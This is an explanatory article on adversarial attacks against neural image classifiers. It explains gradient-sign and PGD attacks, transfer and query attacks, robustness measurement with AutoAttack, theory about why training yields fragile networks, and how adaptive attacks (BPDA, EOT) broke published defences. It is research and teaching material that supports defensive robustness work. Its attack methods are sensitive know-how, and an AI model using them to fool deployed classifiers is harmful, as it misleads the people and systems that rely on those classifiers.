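# Can better learning algorithms stop adversarial attacks on image classifiers?

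## How small perturbations fool image classifiers, and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, and the good ones make few mistakes on ordinary photographs. But someone can usually make a classifier return a wrong label by slightly altering a picture in a way chosen to fool it, even when a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. They have worked on the problem for more than a decade, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) sorts this work into attacks, defences and attempts to explain why adversarial examples exist.

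Some proposed defences add training data, while others change the learning algorithm, meaning the quantity that training minimises or the structure of the model. Judging whether such a change has worked requires some knowledge of how an attacker finds the perturbation and of what published robustness figures measure, since those figures have misled many experienced researchers.

### What the attacker computes

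A digital image is a list of numbers. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 of them (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The network uses this list, written x, to compute a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The scores also depend on the network's weights, which are numbers, often millions of them, that are adjusted during training.

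The loss, L(x, y), is a number that measures how wrong the scores are. It is small when the scores favour the correct label y and large when they favour another. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores to probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of y, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. It changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the procedure on more examples.

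The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(x, y). For the small colour picture, this is a list of 3,072 slopes, one per colour value. A positive slope means that increasing that value a little raises the loss. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, also computes these. This takes about as much computation as one training step, so attacks need little computing power.

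### The definition, and the size of a perturbation

Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to image x, and let y be the correct one. In the form that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use for norm-bounded attacks, a successful adversarial perturbation is a list of changes δ, one per colour value, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. Most papers use one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. For example, shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, while switching one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 under both. The denominator is 255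 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight steps, or about 3% of the full range.

Most experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as deer and truck. ImageNet is a much larger collection of higher-resolution photographs, and its standard benchmark has a thousand classes. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST (where nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper), 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 0.5.

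The budget is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. The budget has to be small enough that the image's correct label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who may shift each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. Some authors drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label, which is how *DeepFool* (2015) defines an adversarial perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes attacks that minimise the perturbation as measured by ℓ2, ℓ∞ or ℓ0, the last of which counts how many values change.

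Research on adversarial attacks took its present form in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented that year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to make a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7 and to get malicious PDF files past detectors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change, measured by ℓ2 norm, that would make a deep network give an image a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried. On MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Perturbations about sixteen times smaller, computed for that classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

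### Why small changes add up: a linear example

The damage a perturbation does depends far more on its direction than on its size. The simplest example is a classifier that computes a single score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and returns one label when s is positive and another when it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. To lower the score as much as possible, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε should change each input value by the full ε, decreasing it where the weight is positive and increasing it where the weight is negative. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, because every term contributes to the decrease.

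A CIFAR-10 picture has n = 3,072 colour values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the absolute weights sum to 30.72, and the attack moves the score by 30.72 × 8/255, or about 0.96. An image that scored +0.9 would then score −0.06 and get the wrong label, though no colour value would have changed by more than about 3% of its range. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the changes to the score would have cancelled out. With all weights exactly 0.01 in size, the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. For the same ε and weights of the same size, a picture with four times as many values allows the attacker four times the shift.

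Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. The arithmetic is sound for a linear classifier, but it may not explain why deep networks are vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the direction derived from this argument than along random directions, the opposite of what the linear account assumes.

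### The gradient-sign attack and projected gradient descent

Whatever its standing as an explanation, the linear argument gave Goodfellow and his co-authors a fast attack. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and obtains the gradient with respect to the input. The size of each slope is then thrown away and only its sign kept, and every colour value moves by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

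x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

For a linear classifier, this is the most damaging perturbation the ℓ∞ budget allows. Applying it to a deep network assumes that the slopes at x stay the same out to the edge of the budget, which was often close enough to true for the attack to work. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

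Slopes in a deep network do change along the way, so a stronger attack takes small steps and measures them again after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation, though the attacker is climbing the loss.) Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget around it; call this x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ.
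3. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Project: wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, bring it back to exactly ε, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In one line, with Π standing for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, then tested it with a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255. Four steps in one direction reach that limit, and any remaining steps adjust the perturbation within it. The network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. The same network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

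### What the attacker knows

Both methods need the gradient, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's structure and weights. An attacker without that knowledge has two main options. One is a query-based attack, in which the attacker submits altered images and observes the output. Square Attack, for example, tries random changes without using a gradient and keeps those that bring the scores closer to an error.

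In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a separate model as a stand-in for the target and computes perturbations against it, which often work on the target too. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations for one small MNIST network and fed the altered digits to a second, smaller one, which misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise of somewhat greater size caused no errors in the second network. The stand-in can work even with little training data. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues trained theirs on 100 files, labelled by querying the target, and evaded detection almost as often as with full knowledge of the target.

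Transfer attacks are still usually weaker than white-box attacks. Against the CIFAR-10 network above, seven-step PGD left 64.2% accuracy when computed on an independently trained copy, and 50.0% when computed on the network itself. Researchers therefore test defences against white-box attackers, reasoning that a defence should not depend on keeping its weights secret. Since white-box attacks should be stronger, a query-based attack that does better than one is a sign that something has probably gone wrong with the gradients.

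### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack. Ideally, robust accuracy would account for every perturbation within the budget, but computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it impractical for large cases. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. Because the attack can miss a perturbation that would fool the classifier, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

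Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. It is the share of test images that a classifier has been proved to label correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Because the proof techniques are conservative, it is often far below the accuracy measured under attack, especially for networks that were not trained for certification. Occasionally the two are close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 93.32% and reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The model's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%.

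Causes of larger overestimates include a badly chosen step size, too few steps and gradient masking. Gradient masking is the most deceptive, because the gradients become useless to the attacker while the model's errors remain. Rounding alone can cause it when the attack uses the cross-entropy loss. If a network's probability for the correct label is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, the computed gradient is zero and PGD cannot make progress. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any predicted labels. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and its accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss but 40.22% under a set of more varied attacks.

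### AutoAttack and RobustBench

That set of attacks is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run with fixed settings so that nobody has to tune it for a new defence and risk tuning it badly. It has four parts. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls and return to the best point found so far. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

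Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components, and for 48 of them the robust accuracy was lower than originally claimed. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models, and thirty for eight of those. The one exception differed by 0.03 points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not a definitive one.

RobustBench, which Croce started with a larger group in 2020, is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed budgets. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field, but objects that it lists only robust models, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy those models lose compared with ordinary ones.

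The founding rules of RobustBench also exclude classifiers whose gradients are zero, those that make random choices while classifying, and those that run an optimisation loop for each image. These features tend to hinder standard attacks without removing the classifier's errors. One model that satisfied the rules still had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%, with its query-based part doing better than its white-box parts. Croce and colleagues treated that as a warning sign and restarted Square Attack thirty times, which reduced the accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints an alert when it detects this pattern. For designs outside the rules, they knew of no standard test that works reliably, so the evaluator must build an adaptive attack, one aimed at the particular defence.

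## Why the learning algorithm may be to blame

Training data rarely leave a classifier only one rule to learn. Many rules can label the same photographs correctly and still behave differently once someone alters the photographs. The case for changing the learning algorithm rests on this freedom:

1. The data allow several classification rules of similar clean accuracy.
2. Some of these rules resist perturbation much better than others.
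3. The objective, the structure of the network and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) decide which rule the network learns.
4. Changing the objective, structure or optimiser can therefore give a more robust classifier without new data.

If every robust rule were far less accurate than the fragile ones, a new learning algorithm could reduce errors on adversarial images only by making more errors on ordinary ones. A new algorithm also wouldn't help if the training data alone determined which rule a network learns, because fixing the problem would then require different data.

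### Two rules for the same data

An invented example shows how the argument could be right. Suppose each input is a list of 3,001 numbers and belongs to class +1 or class −1, which are equally common. One strong coordinate averages +1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 3,000 coordinates are weak. They average +0.03 in class +1 and −0.03 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1, so each is nearly useless alone. Within each class, all the coordinates are independent and normally distributed.

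The most accurate rule is a linear classifier in which each coordinate's weight is its mean in class +1 divided by its variance. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write this rule as sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ), where μ lists the means and Σ holds the variances. Here the strong coordinate gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and each weak one gets 0.03. For an input from class +1,

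average score = 4 × 1 + 3,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 6.7,

variance of the score = 4² × 0.25 + 3,000 × 0.03² × 1 = 6.7.

The standard deviation is √6.7 = 2.59, so the average score is 2.59 standard deviations above zero. A normally distributed score with that average is above zero 99.5% of the time, so the rule's clean accuracy is 99.5%.

Suppose an attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 16/255, or about 0.063. The absolute values of the weights sum to 4 + 3,000 × 0.03 = 94, so the best attack lowers the score by 94 × 16/255, or 5.90. The average score drops to 0.80, which is 0.31 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy drops to 62%.

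A rule that uses only the strong coordinate has an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average is two standard deviations above zero, so clean accuracy is 97.7%. The attacker can lower the average only to 0.937, which is 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so accuracy under attack is 97.0%. The same calculation works for a rule that uses only the weak coordinates.

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 16/255 |
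|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 99.5% | 62% |
| Strong coordinate only | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Weak coordinates only | 95.0% | 3.6% |

More data would not help an ordinary classifier here, because a linear classifier that minimises cross-entropy gets closer to the fragile all-coordinate rule as the number of examples grows. If the objective counted errors under attack, the best weight on each weak coordinate would be zero. Any weight w on a weak coordinate adds 0.03w to the average score, but it also adds noise and lets the attacker subtract 0.063w.

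However, the strong-only rule makes more mistakes on unmodified inputs, with an error rate of 2.3% compared with 0.5% for the all-coordinate rule. Under attack, it is more accurate than the all-coordinate rule only when the perturbation budget exceeds about 4/255.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Photographs do not come with their coordinates sorted into strong and weak. Ilyas and colleagues argue that they nevertheless contain patterns of both kinds, and that ordinary networks rely on the fragile ones. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over all images is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

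E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unmodified images but fails this test. In the invented example, the attack lowers the average of the rescaled sum of the weak coordinates from 0.85 to −0.93, but lowers the strong coordinate's average only from 0.89 to 0.84. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor the strong coordinate for being robust.

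To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels look wrong to a person. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then relabelled the altered image as the target class, so a photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on the original test set, with its correct labels.

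In one version they chose the targets at random, so the visible content of an image was almost unrelated to its new label. The new network still labelled 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In the other version the true class determined the target, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. A network that learned from the visible content would then do worse than guessing on the test set, but the new network labelled 43.7% of the images correctly. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with fixed targets and 96.6% with the original data.

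The perturbations therefore contained patterns that also help to classify unmodified photographs. This would explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar images would learn similar fragile patterns. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The better a design scored on the original test set, the more often perturbations computed for the first network also fooled ordinarily trained networks of that design.

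Another of their experiments bears on whether the algorithm is at fault. They took a network that had been trained on worst-case images to resist attack, and used it to filter the training data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded as it did to the training image. Ordinary training on these new images gave a network with fair robustness on the original test set. When they filtered the data with an ordinary network instead, the newly trained network had good accuracy on unattacked images but almost no robustness.

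Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset, because the same ordinary training produced a robust network once they filtered the images. This is evidence against blaming the algorithm alone. But they made the filter by training on the original photographs with a different objective, so those photographs already contained the information needed for some robustness.

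The journal *Distill* published several replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a perturbation towards "cat" might also add faint robust signs of a cat. He attributed to such signs at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random targets. The result with fixed targets is harder to explain this way, because the robust features point to the wrong class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful for the test set. This suggests that some perturbations exploit faults of one particular classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause.

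Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) raises a more important objection, that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust by combining a useful, robust part with a fragile part unrelated to the label. A network could then drop the fragile part without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that networks trained on the relabelled images would have failed the test if the perturbations had contained only these. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues say the comments helped refine their account. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, concludes that the initial sceptics ended up replicating and largely extending the findings.

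The main result held up after the exchange, but it does not fully explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a rival cause. Superposition is the overlap that arises when a network represents more features than it has neurons.

### Where gradient descent ends up

A large network can usually fit its training examples in many ways, and the training loss may not distinguish between them. Researchers call an optimiser's tendency to favour some of these solutions its implicit bias. They have mostly studied this bias to explain why networks do well on new images, but it can also lead to fragile networks when robust ones are available. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved this for a simple class of networks.

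Their networks have two layers of weights. Each neuron in the first computes a weighted sum of the input plus a constant, called the bias term, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This operation is known as a ReLU. The second layer adds up the neurons' outputs, with positive or negative weights, and the sign of the total is the label. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on one of two standard losses. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe the outcome. Once the loss is low enough that every training example has the correct label, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

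minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where θ lists all the weights and bias terms and N(x) is the network's output. Roughly, gradient flow favours the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

Small weights make a linear classifier more robust, because a perturbation changes its score less. Vardi and colleagues give an example in which small weights make two-layer networks less robust. The example has d training inputs, half in each class, and each input has a single non-zero entry of √d in a different position. The network has one neuron per training input. In the robust version, neuron j has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 for training input xⱼ and is well below its threshold for all the others. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below √d/2 changes a predicted label. For d = 3,072, the number of values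 in a CIFAR-10 image, that bound is 27.7.

Halving the weights and setting the bias terms to zero gives the same output for every training input. It also makes the numbers in θ smaller, so the new network is the better solution to the minimisation problem. But every neuron is now exactly at its threshold for the inputs that belong to other neurons. An attacker can therefore change the label with a perturbation of norm 2√2 (about 2.8), which pushes up all 1,536 neurons of the opposite class by a tiny amount each.

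The general theorem covers training inputs of norm √d that are nearly at right angles to one another. Some network can withstand perturbations proportional to √d on these inputs, but every network that gradient flow can converge to is vulnerable to a much smaller one. A single perturbation of order √(d/m), added to examples of one class and subtracted from examples of the other, changes the labels of all m training examples. The theorem assumes that each class has a sizable share of the examples. It also requires m to be smaller than d, which rules out most real image collections, and it does not cover new images. In experiments on random data, the perturbation still changed the labels of nearly all the examples when m was well above d, and widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

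Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters whose centres have norm √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. Each class consists of several clusters, as "animal" might consist of dogs, cats and birds. They proved that a two-layer network can label new examples almost perfectly and withstand perturbations up to √d/8. Gradient flow, if it fits the training set closely enough, also reaches a network that labels new examples well, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) fools that network on nearly all of them. Near any input, the robust network responds to changes in the direction of one cluster, while the trained network responds to changes in all k directions, so an attacker can combine their effects.

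One result compares the trained network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. If the data form tight clusters, both methods classify new examples correctly, but the nearest-neighbour classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, while the network fails under smaller ones. The same data can therefore give a robust or a fragile classifier, depending on the learning method. However, the result assumes well-separated clusters, which photographs may not form.

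Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, looked for a remedy in almost the same setting. They replaced the ReLU with a function that shrinks a neuron's output when the input and the neuron's weights point in different directions:

output = [max(0, ⟨x, w⟩)]ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

Here ⟨x, w⟩ is the weighted sum, and p = 1 is the ordinary ReLU. Neurons tend to align with the average of all the clusters in a class when p = 1, and with individual clusters when p = 3. For K clusters with centres of norm 1, the averaging classifier fails against perturbations just above 1/√K, while the classifier with one direction per cluster withstands perturbations of almost √2/2. For 100 clusters, these thresholds are 0.1 and about 0.71.

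Min and Vidal proved these figures for classifiers they constructed by hand. They conjectured that gradient flow reaches such classifiers, and supported this with a partial analysis and simulations. In a simulation with ten clusters, the network with p = 1 learned the two class averages, while the network with p = 3 learned all ten cluster centres. Raising p also improved the robustness, and slightly improved the clean accuracy, of a small network that classified MNIST digits as odd or even. But the network's neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the theory does not explain the gain in robustness.

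Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, later proved that ordinary ReLU networks do learn the averages when the clusters are exactly at right angles and the initial weights are small. They also found that, with the ReLU unchanged, gradient descent learns each cluster separately if the training labels name the cluster instead of only the class. The resulting classifier is as robust as the data allow, up to a constant factor. So even where the optimiser's bias causes the fragility, richer labels can remove it without a change of algorithm.

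The training objective also affects which solution the optimiser reaches. For a linear classifier trained on the worst perturbation of each example, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that gradient descent approaches the direction that leaves the largest margin after the attack. The effect of the optimiser itself is harder to predict. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) compares gradient descent with sign descent, which uses only the sign of each slope, in training against ℓ∞ perturbations. Gradient descent generalised better in convolutional networks, the usual design for images, but sign descent did better in a simpler class of networks, so the better choice depended on the network's structure.

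### What robustness costs in accuracy

The most serious objection is to the claim that robust and fragile rules have similar accuracy. If fragile features truly predict the label, a classifier that ignores them loses information. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) describes a simple setting in which this trade-off provably exists. In the invented example, which is of the same kind, the all-coordinate rule is the most accurate rule possible, so no change of algorithm can recover the 1.8 percentage points of accuracy that the strong-only rule loses.

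Experiments on real networks point to the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and finds that smaller perturbations fooled the more accurate ones. The paper suggests that this is because a network that separates similar breeds of dog must react to small differences, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. But a comparison of existing networks cannot show that no network could be both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, the attack-resistant network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, while the ordinary network in the relabelling experiment reached 95.3%. The networks differ in design, so the eight-point gap is only a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust. Some of the gap may also reflect a shortage of data, since robust rules can take more examples to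 learn.

In other settings, robustness does not require giving up accuracy. In the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, the robust network is almost perfectly accurate, and the training method is the only obstacle to finding it. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Training with ordinary losses produces an accurate but fragile classifier, and only training against an attacker finds the robust one. Researchers do not yet know whether photographs resemble these cases or the invented example.

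The relabelling experiments measure how well non-robust features predict the label by themselves, so they cannot show how much accuracy a classifier would lose by ignoring them. That loss depends on how much the non-robust features add to the robust ones. In the invented example, the weak coordinates alone give 95.0% accuracy, but adding them to the strong coordinate improves accuracy by only 1.8 points. If the robust features of a photograph already determined its label, the non-robust ones could be just as predictive by themselves and still add nothing.

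## How attackers adapt to a defence

Changing a network's training objective or structure changes both the rule it learns and the loss that an attacker tries to raise. A standard attack can therefore fail either because the network really makes fewer errors within the perturbation budget or because of gradient masking, and measured robust accuracy looks the same in both cases.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no method does. They argue that every proposed defence should face an adaptive attack, built after the defence is final. The attacker may use every detail of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the attacker starts again on the new version. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues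 (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

### How a defence hides its gradient

Gradient masking can occur when a developer puts a rounding step in front of a classifier. Suppose the step rounds every colour value to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Both 0.30 and 0.31 become 0.25, so the slope of the rounding function is zero there, as it is almost everywhere else. Backpropagation then returns a gradient of zero for the whole image, and PGD has no direction to follow.

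The perturbation still reaches the classifier after rounding. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can raise a colour value from 0.36 to 0.391, which is past the threshold at 0.375, so it rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.25. If the colour values are spread evenly, about one in eight is close enough to a threshold to be pushed across it in the direction the attacker wants. Each of those rounded values changes by about eight times the budget, so on average rounding does not shrink the perturbation.

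Athalye and his co-authors use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, and describe three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of numerical errors or a step like rounding. Stochastic gradients occur when the defence makes random choices, so a gradient computed in one run reflects only that run's choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient then shrinks to almost nothing, or grows too large to use, as it is calculated back through all those passes.

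They also list five signs that something is wrong with an evaluation:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

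Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines defences that inject random noise into the network, and argues that a defence can pass all five checks and still appear robust because its gradients are obfuscated.

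### A smooth stand-in on the backward pass

An attack on a network uses a forward pass to compute the scores from the image, then a backward pass that works from the loss back to the image, multiplying by the slopes of each layer in turn. A single layer without useful slopes makes the result useless for the whole network. Athalye and colleagues deal with such a layer by running the real defence on the forward pass and using the slopes of a similar, smooth function on the backward pass. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

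Many defences clean up the image with some function g before passing it to a classifier f. Since g(x) is meant to look like x, the simplest stand-in for g is the function that returns its input unchanged, which has a slope of 1. This gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the cleaned image g(x).

In the rounding example, the attacker would round the image, compute the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and apply the resulting step to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker still has to use the real layer on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and did not work at all against another.

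One defence they broke with BPDA is thermometer encoding. Its developers wanted to make networks less linear, in response to Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. The encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on such inputs, so the developers devised their own attack for testing and for adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. On CIFAR-10, against attacks with a budget of about 8/255, they reported 50% accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

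Their own results included a warning sign. Accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack, which used perturbations computed on a different network. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding, on the backward pass only, with a version whose entries rise gradually instead of switching from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% with adversarial training. A network with adversarial training and no encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

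### Averaging over random choices

Some defences alter the image or the network at random each time they classify. The attacker then wants a perturbation that works for most of the random choices, so the useful quantity is the gradient of the average output. This equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate by running the defence n times:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · (∇ₓ f_r₁(x) + … + ∇ₓ f_rₙ(x)).

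Here r stands for the random choices in one run, and E for the average over them. The method is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Its developers had tested it only against attacks that took a single gradient step, computed from a single run of the network. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs at every step and fixed a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Their attack reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

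Another defence resized each ImageNet picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position inside a border. Its developers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on the images that the network had originally labelled correctly. They had considered an attack that averaged over many more resizings but rejected it as "computationally impossible". EOT takes a few new random samples at each step, which takes much less computation than covering every possibility. It brought accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the defence gave the wrong label ten times out of ten.

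### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attack without offering a proof. This excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed to resist only attackers without access to the network. The developers of one of the nine had proposed it for analysing adversarial examples and did not intend it as a defence.

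Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, under the threat models that the developers had stated. They only partly broke the seventh, which uses a generative model to clean images of digits and kept 55% accuracy. They could not reduce the claimed accuracy of the other two defences, which both train the network on adversarial examples. One was the network of Mądry and colleagues. The other had a much lower claimed accuracy, about 16% at half the usual budget.

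### Fitting the attack to the defence

By 2020, most developers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defences, and Tramèr and colleagues asked whether this had solved the problem. They selected thirteen defences from papers accepted at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each defence had to illustrate a distinct idea, so when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported on all thirteen, including some that turned out to fail for similar reasons.

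Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model. This shows that peer review and the developers' own adaptive tests were poor protection against false claims, but it doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general because the thirteen weren't a random sample. When the team contacted the developers, all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

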